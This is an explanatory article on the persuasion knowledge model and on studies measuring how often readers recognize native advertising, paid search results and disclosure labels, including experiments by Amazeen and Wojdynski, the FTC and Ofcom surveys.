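# Persuasion knowledge and whether audiences recognize covert persuasion

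## The persuasion knowledge model and its terms

Persuasion knowledge consists of a person's beliefs about who tries to persuade people, why they do it, which tactics they use, and how to respond. Friestad and Wright (1994) coined the term in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, a consumer research paper that describes how people develop these beliefs and use them when someone tries to sell them something or change their minds. Researchers have since extended the model from television commercials and sales talk to sponsored articles, influencers and chatbots. Disguised persuasion is the hard case for the model because people can apply their persuasion knowledge to a message only if they suspect it is meant to persuade them.

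Suppose a woman whose boiler is failing reads an article about heat pumps on her usual newspaper's website. A heat pump manufacturer paid for the article, but it has a headline, a byline and photographs, and it sensibly explains why a household might switch. The words "partner content" appear above the headline in small grey type, but she misses them or they mean nothing to her. She takes the article for reporting and comes away with a good opinion of one brand, though a month later she can't say where she got it.

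The article is native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it. This is a form of covert persuasion, in which somebody hides the source or purpose of a message or disguises it as something else. The grey line is a disclosure, a label or statement telling the audience that somebody paid for the content or means it to persuade. The woman is the target, the person the manufacturer aims to persuade. Recognition would have meant noticing that the article was advertising, and understanding of intent would have meant also grasping what the manufacturer wanted from her. Whatever she did next is called coping.

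The remaining term, agent, refers in the model to the party whom the target sees as responsible for the persuasion attempt. An outsider would name the manufacturer, but the woman would name nobody, or perhaps a reporter with no stake in the matter, so to her no persuasion attempt has taken place.

### The 1994 model

Friestad and Wright argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Researchers typically varied some feature of a message, such as the expertise of its source, and measured whether opinions of the product changed, without considering the recipient's ideas about why the message was designed that way. Friestad and Wright made those ideas part of the explanation. In their account, persuasion resembles a game in which buyer and seller each have goals and a working theory of what the other is trying to do.

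Wright anticipated part of the 1994 model in 1986 with the "schemer schema", a mental template of what consumers expect from people who scheme to influence them. Everyday Psych's *The Schemer’s Schema* gives the example of a car salesperson who opens with a compliment, which a buyer with this schema is unlikely to take as small talk. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, in a 2026 conference paper, describe the 1994 model as an extension of this earlier work on skepticism toward marketers. The extension changed the tone, because "schemer" implies an agent out to take advantage, whereas the later model allows for agents whom the target trusts and tactics she does not mind.

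The target brings three kinds of knowledge to an encounter. Besides persuasion knowledge, she has agent knowledge, her beliefs about the character, competence and aims of this persuader, and topic knowledge, her beliefs about the product or issue. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* illustrates the three with a car purchase. Persuasion knowledge includes knowing that "another customer is interested" is a stock line. Agent knowledge includes knowing that some dealerships deserve more trust than others, and topic knowledge includes reliability ratings and usual prices.

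When people lack one kind of knowledge, they rely more on another. With a new or unfamiliar product, for example, they have little topic knowledge and rely more on what they know about persuasion. The reader with the failing boiler is reading about heat pumps because she knows little about them. Her persuasion knowledge would help her here, but nothing in the article has prompted her to use it. Her agent knowledge misleads her, because she extends her justified trust in the newspaper's reporters to a text they did not write.

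The target also sees only part of what the manufacturer is doing. In the model, the persuasion attempt includes the agent's plan and purposes as the target imagines them. The persuasion episode is the part of the attempt she can observe directly, such as a sales call, a single advertisement or one sponsored article. She infers the rest from these episodes. If she later sees the same brand in a suspiciously similar article elsewhere, she may revise her view of the first one.

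Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what must happen in a person's mind for persuasion to work, for instance that an advertisement must catch attention, stir a feeling or win trust. It also includes beliefs about which tactics produce these effects. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, people switch fluently between the roles of target and agent while the knowledge stays intact. For example, a person uses the same knowledge when selling a used bicycle as when shopping for a sofa.

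The beliefs that make up persuasion knowledge may be wrong, despite the word "knowledge". Friestad and Wright (1995), in *Persuasion Knowledge*, compared what lay people and consumer researchers believe about how television advertising affects its audience, and found that the two groups shared many basic beliefs but differed on some. This overlap is mildly reassuring about the public, but it does not establish that either group is right. Most television commercials are also easy to recognize as advertising, so the comparison has little bearing on whether people can recognize disguised advertising.

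Two further beliefs concern whether a tactic works and whether it is fair. These judgments can differ, as when a traveller thinks a countdown clock on a booking site is effective but underhand. Together they make up the target's view of how competent the agent is at persuading. Judgments of fairness may in turn depend on how people think persuasion works. In *Dual Process Intuitions*, Khon, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed three studies around the hypothesis that people consider persuasion more immoral when they think it works quickly and with little effort from the target than when they think it works through slow deliberation. If so, a disguised advertisement may seem especially unfair once people find it out, because the disguise works before they deliberate.

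### When a feature becomes a tactic

The best-known idea in the 1994 paper is the change of meaning, which happens when a person starts to see some feature of a message as a tactic and so reads it and responds to it differently. The plainest example is a salesperson's compliment. A buyer who first took it as a remark about her taste now takes the same words as a sign that the salesperson wants something and has chosen flattery as a way to get it.

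In the heat pump article, the candidates would be the byline, the even tone and the homeowner who describes her lower bills. A reader who takes the piece for journalism treats the homeowner as evidence. A reader who recognizes it as advertising knows that the manufacturer chose this homeowner, probably from many, and may wonder about the others. That reader may also come to see the tone, which she had first found balanced, as part of the disguise.

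Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the model to "washing", in which a company claims more virtue than it has, as in greenwashing. They consider the moment when customers begin to suspect washing important in practice, because from then on the company's communication has a negative effect instead of a positive one.

The same change happens to whole populations, more slowly. Chen Xing gives the example of telemarketing, where people who once listened politely to a script now hear "limited time offer" and know what sort of call it is. As a tactic becomes familiar, its effect may fade, and agents move on to tactics that people have not yet learned to recognize. Research findings therefore become dated. An experiment in which readers failed to recognize a format may not describe readers who have since lived with it for ten years. It may also overstate their ability to recognize the format if the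 format has changed since the experiment.

### From exposure to coping

Most of the model concerns what people do once they believe that somebody is trying to persuade them. With covert persuasion, they may never form that belief. The model implies a sequence of steps: exposure to the message, noticing a cue, recognition, understanding of intent, and coping. A person can drop out at any step, and she needs something different at each.

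People can be exposed to persuasion without any sign that it is persuasion. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) studied questions about people's own intentions, which look like harmless research. Answering one can change how a person later behaves, often without their being aware of it. Williams and colleagues contrast this with overt persuasion attempts, which people are more likely to filter through their persuasion knowledge. Readers can also see a message without its disclosure label, for example when they see only the headline in a news feed where the publisher has left the label out.

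A cue is anything that might reveal that a message is meant to persuade, such as a label, a brand name that comes up too often, or praise that mentions no drawbacks. The agent may have removed the cue, or it may be visible but in a spot where nobody looks. Knowing more about advertising will not fix the second problem, because it is a failure of attention.

To recognize persuasion, the reader must connect the cue with the right category. The woman might read "partner content" and suppose that the newspaper shares articles with another newspaper. Adults often fail at this step when advertising looks like news. People also make the opposite mistake and take a reporter's honest enthusiasm for paid promotion. The effects the model describes follow from believing that a message is persuasion, even when that belief is false, so suspicion can drive readers away from a message that wasn't meant to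 persuade them.

A reader who knows that an article is an advertisement may still misjudge its purpose or miss how it persuades. She might think the manufacturer only wants to improve its reputation, when the article is meant to get her to fill in a form so that a salesman will visit. Or she may see that it is meant to sell her a pump but not that it relies on readers' trust in the newspaper. Knowing only that the article is an advertisement is of limited use, because she still does not know which of its claims to doubt.

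Coping can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. A reader may lack the time or topic knowledge to check the claims. If she decides to discount what she has read, she has to guess by how much, because she can't know what she would have thought without reading the article. She may discount too much and reject sound advice along with the sales pitch. Coping is also harder if she learns who paid for the article a month later, when she must correct an opinion whose origin she has forgotten.

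Friestad and Wright used "coping" to mean the target's efforts to keep control of the outcome and reach her own goals, which need not involve resisting. She may want an accurate view of the product, or to get better at handling salespeople. She may want to judge a company she expects to deal with for years, and how it tries to persuade her helps her do that. A reader who recognizes the heat pump article as persuasion can ignore it, argue with it, or discount its comparisons while keeping its technical figures, which the manufacturer is well placed to know. She can also decide that its case is fair and buy the pump.

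Some of what people know about persuasion can give them reasons to trust it. Kellogg Insight (2017), reporting on research by Kent Grayson and Mathew Isaac, notes that consumers trust some tactics more than others and form ideas about when to believe an advertisement, as well as when marketers are deceiving them. Experienced targets may even respect a persuasion attempt that is skilful and courteous.

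If people like a brand equally whether or not they recognized its advertisement as advertising, recognition may have failed to help those who recognized it, or it may have helped them reach a favorable judgment that they would stand by. Researchers cannot tell which from an attitude score alone. A weakness of the model is that it allows recognition to lead to rejection, acceptance or anything in between, so it rules out very few results unless researchers specify the target's goal, and few experiments find out what that goal was.

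### Knowing in general and noticing in the moment

Researchers distinguish dispositional persuasion knowledge, which a person has in general, from situational persuasion knowledge, which a particular message activates. A reader may know that companies pay newspapers to run articles that look like journalism, yet fail to recognize one while reading it. Questions about sponsored articles in general assess dispositional knowledge, while questions about the article a person has just read assess situational knowledge.

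Whether people use their general knowledge of persuasion depends partly on the message and partly on the person. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people focused on avoiding losses ("prevention-focused") with people focused on gains ("promotion-focused"). The two groups evaluated brands alike when manipulative intent was glaring and when nothing pointed to it. When the signs were present but not obvious, their evaluations differed, and the prevention-focused people were more vigilant. When the experimenters made participants suspicious of manipulation beforehand, the promotion-focused people reacted much as the prevention-focused people did, so they evidently already had the knowledge but had lacked a reason to use it.

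People's use of persuasion knowledge also depends on how much attention they can spare. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, mentally busy people used it less unless the ulterior motive came readily to mind.

The 1994 model explains what people know about persuasion better than it explains what activates that knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2023), in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, proposed adding people's knowledge of how marketing works in the media and the situational cues that activate it. This addition fits the heat pump case. A reader can know every car sales tactic without knowing that a newspaper may have a department that writes articles for advertisers. The words "partner content" activate nothing for her because she lacks that knowledge. Another reader knew about such departments but was in a hurry. Both took the article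 for reporting, but teaching would help only the first reader, and a bigger label would do more for the second.

### Criticisms of the model

Much of the criticism of the model comes from people who work with it. One complaint is that its central term, persuasion knowledge, has become too loose. Researchers have used it for the ability to tell an advertisement from an article, understanding of a seller's aim, insight into tactics, opinions about fairness, confidence in one's own resistance, and dislike of advertising. These need not go together. A television viewer can know that a carmaker paid to have its car in a chase scene and not mind. The looseness is especially harmful when measures of persuasion knowledge include dislike or skepticism. A finding that persuasion knowledge goes with a lower opinion of the brand is then nearly circular, because both measures partly capture the same negative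 attitude.

Defenders can answer that the breadth was deliberate. Ordinary people's beliefs about persuasion range this widely, and a narrower concept would have left most of them out. Researchers can also split the concept and measure its parts separately, as some now do. This improves new studies but does little for older ones, which often used questions written for a particular setting. One team asks whether the material was advertising, yes or no. Another asks how strongly people agree that it was meant to influence them, and a third has them describe its purpose in their own words. The woman who read about heat pumps could easily fail the yes-or-no question and then agree, on reflection, that the article was meant to influence her.

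*Comparing measures of persuasion knowledge adapted for young children* (2019) cites a review of 25 studies, mostly of older children, which found inconsistent support or none for the effects that researchers expected children's persuasion knowledge to have. The knowledge may do little to help children when they see an advertisement, or the questions may have failed to measure it. Nobody can say with much confidence which explanation is right, because the instruments differ from study to study.

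A more serious objection for research on recognition is that experiments often give participants the knowledge being studied. Researchers commonly prompt persuasion knowledge before measuring its effects, and their prompts tend to focus on how advertisers mislead. In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones that raised both good and bad motives an advertiser might have. Across three experiments with more than 2,500 people from three participant pools, they found that the choice of prompt could change how skeptical people became. Some of the skepticism that the literature attributes to persuasion knowledge may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

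Balanced prompts are a fair remedy if the question is what people do with their persuasion knowledge once they are using it, but not if the question is whether they would have used it unprompted. Any prompt that mentions advertisers' motives, however even-handedly, reveals that there is an advertiser. So does a questionnaire item about whether the article participants just read was trying to sell them something, and people reading at home get no such cue.

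Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, judge the existing research more favorably. They see it as a major strength that researchers have studied effects that apply to advertising in traditional media. They want researchers to move on to content marketing, where companies publish material that people might read or watch for its own sake, and to develop more theory to explain the effects already observed. They suggest looking to dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, effortless thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

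In a dual-process account of persuasion knowledge, readers thinking fast would take the layout of a newspaper page as a sign of news, and only readers thinking slowly would ask who paid for it. Most readers would therefore miss a well-disguised ad unless something interrupted them. But recognition can also become fast with practice, as it has for people who hang up on a telemarketer after a few words. A dual-process account would have to explain which cues people learn to catch without effort, how long the learning takes, and whether it can keep up with agents who change the cues.

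## How often people recognize advertisements that look like news or search results

Experiments support the prediction that most readers don't recognize a well-disguised advertisement, though reported recognition rates for native advertising range from fewer than one reader in ten to about half. The rates vary partly because some paid articles are easier to recognize as advertising than others. Much of the variation also comes from differences in how researchers asked the question and which answers they counted as recognition.

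Readers have many chances to mistake native advertising for news. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, cite a count in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites ran native advertising in 2015 and 2016. They also cite a survey in which over half of independent local news sites sold it, up from 20% a year earlier.

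### An experiment with one paid article

Amazeen and Wojdynski had the polling firm YouGov show a web page to a representative sample of 800 US adults in January and February 2017. The page held a 515-word article about Americans using smartphones for banking. The article was a real native advertisement that Brandpoint had produced for Bank of America.

The researchers made 26 versions of the page. In 24 of them, a label disclosed the sponsorship, and its wording and design varied. About 60 people saw one of the other two, which presented the same text as ordinary journalism under a reporter's byline, with a display ad in the middle that was visibly separate from the text. Some participants saw the article on a Vox page. The rest saw it in the New York Times if they had called themselves liberal and in the Wall Street Journal if they had called themselves conservative, so that dislike of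 a partisan newspaper would not affect their answers.

After reading, participants wrote down what they had been thinking, did an unrelated task and answered questions about the publisher. The researchers also asked whether there had been any advertising on the page. The 48% who said yes then explained in their own words where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. Two assistants read the explanations and counted a participant as having recognized the ad if she mentioned anything about the article, or the page as a whole, being or seeming like advertising. By that count, only 9% of the people shown the native ad recognized it.

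Amazeen and Wojdynski's yes-or-no question alone would have overstated how many readers recognized the native ad. About half (48%) said they had noticed advertising, a figure that appears to cover all 800 participants. Even if everyone who saw the display ad said yes, at least 320 or so of the 738 people who saw the native ad must have said yes too, and only about 65 of them were referring to the article. So at least four in five of those who reported advertising on a page with a native ad meant something else or could not say what they had noticed.

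It is unclear what else they had in mind, because the picture in the native versions was an ordinary photograph. They may have meant the sponsor's logo, which appeared beside the label in half of the versions. Amazeen and Wojdynski mention an earlier experiment by Wojdynski in which a logo helped people recognize the advertisement but also led more of them to mistake the label itself for a display ad. Readers who make that mistake see the disclosure but think the bank bought only a small box above the article.

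The 9% may be too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski coded ambiguous answers as recognition, which raises the figure, but they concede that some participants may have thought "advertising" meant only display ads. Those participants could have known that the bank had paid for the article and still answered no, and the researchers would not then have asked them to explain. Forgetting may also have lowered the figure. When asked to pick the publisher from a list of five, only 27% of those who had seen the Vox page chose correctly, compared with 38% for the New York Times and 42% for the Wall Street Journal. People who had forgotten the publisher could easily have forgotten a label too.

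Correcting either problem probably wouldn't raise the 9% figure above half. Other experiments, including one in which Wojdynski and Evans combined a survey with eye tracking, have often found that fewer than 20% of readers identified sponsored articles as advertising.

The label affected how many readers recognized the advertisement, but few did with any wording. The rate was 3.4% with "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content" or similar wording, and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" followed by the sponsor's name. It was 11.0% with a large label on a red background and 5.5% with small light-grey text. With the bank's logo the rate was 10.5%, and without it 6.6%. This last difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it once the researchers also accounted for readers' characteristics.

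The odds that readers reported that an article was an advertisement were 3.66 times as high with the plainest wording as with the vaguest. Even so, seven in eight readers of an article headed "paid advertisement" didn't report that it was one.

Differences among readers predicted recognition at least as well as differences among labels. When Amazeen and Wojdynski added age, education and other reader characteristics to their statistical model, a measure of how well it accounted for recognition rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Each additional year of education multiplied the odds of recognition by 1.32, so four more years would roughly triple them. Each additional year of age multiplied those odds by 0.97, so thirty more years would reduce them to about 40% of their starting value. In a companion paper on the same experiment, Amazeen and Wojdynski found that people who used news media to get information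 were also more likely to recognize the advertisement.

Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that younger people had higher odds of recognizing the ads because they read more of their news online and so have had more practice, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model. But hardly anyone recognized the ads overall.

### Asking about each example

Researchers can avoid the confusion over display ads by pointing to a piece of content and asking whether somebody paid for it. Hyman, Franklyn and colleagues (2017) did this in *Going Native*, an online survey in which people looked at images of native ads, ordinary ads and real editorial content. On average, 37% judged the native ads to be paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary ads.

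The 37% is four times Amazeen and Wojdynski's rate, and the question probably explains much of the gap. "Paid" is broader than "advertising", and a person may use it for an article that she would never call an ad. The question also prompts her to search the image for signs of payment, which Amazeen and Wojdynski's readers had no reason to do. Even for ordinary advertising, only 81% of answers were correct, with the rest wrong or unsure, so a perfect score for disguised advertising would be unrealistic.

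Direct questions can overstate recognition, however, because a respondent who answers "paid" to everything will appear to recognize every native advertisement. The 37% therefore means little without the same people's answers about real editorial content. If many of them called that paid too, part of the 37% reflects general suspicion.

Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment happens to contain a small check of this kind. Of the 60 or so people who saw the banking article under a reporter's byline, two said that the whole article was advertising. That is about 3%, much the same as the 3.4% who recognized the article when it carried the words "partner content". Two people are too few to rest much on, but the comparison raises the possibility that the vaguest label did nothing at all. (As it happens, the two were right about where the text had come from.)

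Surveys also need to offer answers that fit what respondents think. The content marketing firm Contently and its partners surveyed people about four native ads, including one for Wendy's in the New York Times and one for Ford on BuzzFeed. Nieman Lab reported that 34% called the ads editorial content and 43% chose a middle option, a hybrid of editorial and advertising. That leaves at most 23% who called them advertising. Counting "hybrid" answers as recognition would raise that maximum to 66%.

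Calling a native ad both an article and an advertisement could be counted as a success, since it is both, and a reader who says so may understand it better than one who calls it simply an ad. But some people in Contently's focus groups seem to have been confused. One man knew that General Electric and Business Insider had created an ad together, and reasoned that because it was a joint effort, maybe it wasn't an ad. In the same survey, 44% could not correctly name the company that had paid. Contently sells content marketing, so its survey calls for some caution, although these results don't make content marketing look good.

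Kasey Windels of the University of Florida and Lance Porter of Louisiana State University tested whether people recognize native ads on the home pages of news sites as quickly and as well as they recognize banners. Hackley reports in *Examining Consumers’ Recognition of Native and Banner Advertising on News Website Home Pages* that 32% of participants could not identify any of the seven native ads they came across. People took almost three times as long to identify a native ad as a banner.

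The 32% are participants who recognized none of the seven ads. The other 68% recognized at least one, which doesn't show that they can generally recognize native advertising. The share of ads that participants recognized could be anywhere from just under 10%, if everyone in that 68% spotted exactly one ad, to 68%, if they all spotted all seven. Hyman and colleagues' 37% is within that range, and Amazeen and Wojdynski's 9% is just below it.

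People seem to differ a good deal in how well they recognize these ads. If every participant had the same 37% chance of spotting each ad, independently of the others, only about 4% would have missed all seven, not 32%. Either these ads were harder to recognize than those in Hyman and colleagues' survey, or a sizeable group of people hardly ever recognizes the format. Windels and Porter expected people who are skeptical of advertising to do better but found no sign that they did, because readers looked where they expected to find news regardless of what they thought of advertisers.

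### Listening for recognition without asking

Under the policy of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, an advertisement is deceptive if it materially misleads consumers about its commercial nature. Whether people recognize advertisements is therefore a legal question as well as a psychological one. The FTC's *An Exploration of Consumers’ Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017) reports a study from 2014 and 2015 in which 48 people came one at a time to a usability laboratory. Any question about advertising hints to participants what is being studied, so the FTC staff tried to avoid asking one.

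Each participant worked through eight sets of web pages, half on a computer and half on a phone. Four sets were Google and Bing search results for things like air purifiers and vitamin D. The other four were media sites with native ads, including a car review that promoted a Subaru and a newspaper article about a woman's hair loss that promoted a salon. Participants said aloud what they were thinking and answered general questions about items that included unpaid decoys. The moderator waited until after the last set to ask whether they had seen any ads. Participants did not know that the FTC was involved or what the study was about.

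Coders then reviewed the recordings and classified each ad as recognized, not recognized, or unclear. On average, participants recognized 47% of the ads when they carried the sites' original labels and 68% when they carried labels that the staff had improved.

Forty-seven percent is a surprisingly high rate for people who hadn't been asked whether they were looking at ads, and several features of the study help explain it. People who have to comment aloud on a page look at it more closely than they would at home. More than 62% of the participants had a college degree, and in Amazeen and Wojdynski's sample, more educated people were more likely to recognize advertising. The 47% figure also combines search ads with native ads, and some of the ads were easy to recognize. A substantial majority of participants recognized an article promoting home alarms as advertising once they reached its text,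 even though the page had no label. They did much worse on the Subaru review and the hair-loss article.

The coders also had to make difficult judgments, and two people coding the same sessions agreed 79% of the time. The staff based their main results on the judgments of one of the two, an expert consultant. When they reran the analysis with the other coders' judgments, the improvement from better labels shrank only from 21 percentage points to 18.5. A harder problem is that a participant may recognize an ad and not mention it. For search ads, about three quarters of the improvement came from fewer cases in the "unclear" class. Better labels may have helped those participants recognize the ads, or may just have led them to say "ad" out loud.

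Some participants called an item an ad when they saw its headline, then clicked on it and decided that the article was not really an ad. Others changed their minds in the opposite direction. Researchers who ask only once, at the end, record only the final judgment.

The staff also considered whether eye movements could replace judgments about what people said, but a short glance is poor evidence that someone has recognized an ad. Participants spent 21% less time looking at ads with improved labels. If they had looked away sooner because they recognized the ads, the effect should have shrunk once the staff took recognition into account. Instead it grew slightly, to 25%, so people looked away sooner whether or not they had recognized the ad.

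### Search results

A paid search result looks much like the unpaid results below it. Only about half of people pass tests of whether they can tell the links a company bought from the ones the search engine ranked highest, even though most people use search engines often enough to have had practice. Paid results are also less disguised than advertisements written as whole articles.

Some participants in the FTC staff's study used "ad" for any search result that promoted a company or its products, whether or not anybody had paid for it. This complicates such tests, because a participant could correctly call a paid link an ad without recognizing that it was paid for. The staff therefore told coders not to count a search ad as recognized just because a participant said it led to a company selling something. For native ads, saying that an item probably led to a sales pitch did count, so the two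 halves of the study had different standards of recognition.

ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results* describes a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which 1,328 people looked at the results of a Google search. Interviewers pointed out the first three results, each marked with the word "Ad" in an orange box, and asked whether these were adverts or paid links, the best or most relevant results, or the most popular results with other users. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

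Sixty percent chose the description that mentioned payment. Some of them may also have said that these were the best results, which would suggest they didn't fully understand what the payment was for. ClickZ also reports a figure of 49%, apparently for those who chose only the payment description. The headline about a majority of web users is true only if the 49% figure is used.

The survey task was easy, since interviewers had pointed at the links, the label was in color, and the right answer was on the card. Four in ten respondents still did not choose that answer, and inattention can hardly explain why. They seem not to have known what "Ad" meant in a list of search results, or not to have believed that a search engine would sell the top places.

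Recent figures are close to the stricter count. *Top trends from our latest look at the UK's media lives* (Ofcom, 2025), as reprinted by YouthLink Scotland, reports that 51% of respondents identified the top results of a Google search as sponsored links. A year later the figure was 52%, according to *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026), which cites Ofcom's newest survey. Ofcom changed its method between the two surveys and treats this year's trends as indicative only, but the figures don't suggest that people are getting much better at recognizing these ads.

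Older people recognized advertising more often than younger people in Ofcom's 2025 results, the reverse of Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment. Among people over 65, 59% identified the sponsored links, against 37% of those aged 16 to 24. The low figure for young people is surprising if growing up with the internet helps people recognize its advertising, since search results are its most familiar page. The survey and the experiment are compatible if people learn to recognize one format at a time, and practice with online news teaches them little about search. The difference may also have more to do with the questions, since one asked respondents to choose a description of three links and the other asked them to recall a web page. Price reports 52% for ages 16 to 24 in the newest survey. That would be a remarkable rise in one year, and the figure is identical to the one for all adults, so it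 may be an error.

People are far more confident than these results justify. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 81% of UK adults feel confident about recognizing advertising online. Price compares this with the 52% and describes a gap between people's perceived and actual ability. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who say they can recognize advertising are probably thinking of banners and video commercials, which most people do recognize. Their confidence becomes a problem when they extend it to formats they have never learned to identify, because they then have no reason to look more closely.

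### Why there is no single recognition rate

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Format | What people had to do | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen and Wojdynski | One sponsored news article | Say whether the page had advertising, then where and why | 738 US adults shown the native ad | 9% |
| Hyman and colleagues | Images of native ads | Judge whether each example was paid content | Online respondents | 37% |
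| Contently, in Nieman Lab | Four native ads | Call each editorial, hybrid or advertising | Survey participants | At most 23% "advertising" |
| Windels and Porter, in Hackley | Seven native ads on news home pages | Identify the ads | Study participants | 68% found at least one |
| FTC | Search and native ads with original labels | Think aloud, with no question about ads until the end | 48 people in a laboratory | 47% |
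| Earlier Ofcom survey, in ClickZ | Top three Google results | Choose among three descriptions | 1,328 people | 60%, or 49% on a stricter count |
| Ofcom 2025, in YouthLink Scotland | Top Google results | Identify the results as sponsored | UK respondents | 51% |
| Ofcom 2026, in Price | Paid search results | Identify the results as paid | UK adults | 52% |

The same reader with the same opinion would get different scores in these studies. Suppose the woman with the failing boiler had noticed the words "partner content" and concluded that a manufacturer had helped the newspaper with its article. If Amazeen and Wojdynski asked her whether the page carried advertising, she would probably think of banners, say no and count as fooled. Hyman and colleagues would ask whether the article was paid content, and she might well say yes and count as having recognized it. In Contently's survey she would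 choose "hybrid". In the FTC's laboratory the result would depend on whether she mentioned a sales pitch while being recorded.

None of these scores is simply wrong, because she knows that a company was involved but not that it paid for the whole article and had final say over it. Researchers have to decide how much a reader must understand to count as recognizing an ad, and they have set different thresholds. Amazeen and Wojdynski mention a related finding by Kim and Hancock that paid articles, compared with display ads, brought to mind ideas connected with persuasion but not the idea of an advertisement.

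The measured recognition rate depends as much on which ads researchers choose as on which question they ask. Nobody has a complete list of native ads from which to draw a fair sample, so researchers pick a few. Amazeen and Wojdynski used one bland article on a subject where a bank's interest is easy to miss. An ad for pain-relief supplements would have produced a higher rate with the same readers and question. Averaging over several ads is safer, but the result still describes only those ads.

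The native advertising figures come from studies carried out or published between 2014 and 2019, and the format changed during that period. FTC staff cite a MediaRadar review in which the share of publisher sites that did not clearly label native ads fell from 70% to 37% in a single year. Ofcom's findings on search ads are the best indication of how much people improve with more years of practice, and they suggest that the improvement is small.

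The low figures are probably closer than the high ones to how often people at home notice that an article is advertising. At home, nobody asks readers whether the article was paid for, offers them the right answer on a card or waits for them to comment. Amazeen and Wojdynski's participants did have to answer a question, but it came after they had finished reading and did not point to the article. They had also agreed to read the whole piece for a study, which is more attention than most sponsored articles get. But regular readers of a newspaper know its usual layout and may notice when a page looks slightly off, while a stranger shown a single page in an experiment lacks that advantage.

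## What a disclosure label does and when it fails

Publishers and regulators rely on disclosure labels to keep readers from mistaking native advertising for news. Yet even with the clearest wording Amazeen and Wojdynski tested, seven in eight readers did not report having read an advertisement. A label can help only readers who see it, read it, understand that it means somebody paid, connect it with the right piece of content, and take it into account when judging that content. The woman who read about heat pumps beneath the words "partner content" could have failed at any of these steps. Researchers have found readers failing at each one, though few studies follow the same readers through all of them.

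### Seeing and reading the label

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) varied the wording and position of labels in two experiments. In the first, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 242 people read a page with two stories, one editorial and the other a native ad that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The ad came in 12 versions, with differently worded labels at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Only 17 people (7%) identified the ad as advertising.

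In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes and found that 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom, and 90% when it was in the middle. Readers in both experiments were also more likely to recognize the ad when the label was in the middle, and the researchers attributed the effect of position to how much people looked at the label. Readers may skip the strip above a headline because websites often put banners and menus there. The label's design may also have contributed. According to The Drum (2016), the label in the middle was in an outlined box, which would be hard to miss whatever it contained.

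Readers often looked at the label without recognizing the article as advertising. Only 17% of participants in the eye-tracking experiment identified it as advertising, although about 63% looked at the label, assuming equal numbers saw each label position. Even if everyone who recognized the ad had looked at the label, nearly three quarters of those who looked did not recognize it.

Television and film audiences miss labels too. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and listed the share of participants who remembered a label they had been shown. It ranged from 16% in a study of film clips to 76% in one of television. The share was 29% for labels on advertorials, which are magazine advertisements laid out like articles. Viewers remembered a label better if it came in the middle or at the end of a program than at the beginning,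 and worse if they were absorbed in the program.

Some of those viewers had probably seen the label and forgotten it. One of the reviewed studies tracked viewers' eyes during a police series instead of testing their memory, and between 8% and 94% of them looked at the label, depending on its type. A look counted if it lasted at least 80 milliseconds, long enough to notice something but hardly long enough to read a sentence.

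People scrolling through a social media feed have even less time to notice labels. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 152 users as they scrolled for just under two minutes through a mock Instagram feed of 8 real advertisements and 21 ordinary posts. On average, users' eyes stopped 5.0 times on a sponsored post and 6.5 times on an ordinary one. Users who looked early at the disclosure or at a button such as "shop now" often paid less attention to the rest of the post. In interviews afterwards, users watched a replay of their eye movements and explained them. Some had not noticed the labels until late in their viewing, and others felt misled by how subtle the ads were.

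The persuasion knowledge model can accommodate this result, because scrolling past an ad is a form of coping. Why the users moved on is less certain, since they were not randomly assigned to look at the label early. A user who already suspected an ad may have glanced at the label to confirm it. In the FTC staff's study, too, a short look did not reliably indicate recognition.

People may react to a label before they take in what it means. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at faces, some of them labeled as made by AI or by a human. Labeled faces produced a stronger early electrical response than unlabeled ones, and the response hardly differed between the two labels. These were not advertising labels, and viewers had four seconds for each face, longer than people usually spend on an item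 in a feed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat eye tracking as a measure of reading.

### Understanding that somebody paid

Publishers have labeled paid content with many phrases. MediaShift's *Native ads even with labels confuse readers* (2016) found "Paid Post" in the New York Times and "Paid Placement" in the Texas Tribune, while other sites used "Brought to you by", "Content from" or "BrandVoice". Only the first two mention payment. "Brought to you by" could also describe a concert that a company had merely paid for.

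Wojdynski and Evans found that readers were seven times as likely to identify the ad when the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used the vaguer "brand voice" or "presented by". But only 17 readers recognized the ad, so a few more recognitions could have changed that ratio substantially. If the two groups were the same size, about 15 of those readers saw the clearer labels and 2 saw the vaguer ones. Two more recognitions under the vaguer labels would have cut the ratio to about four. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size, since Amazeen and Wojdynski later found a similar difference among many more readers.

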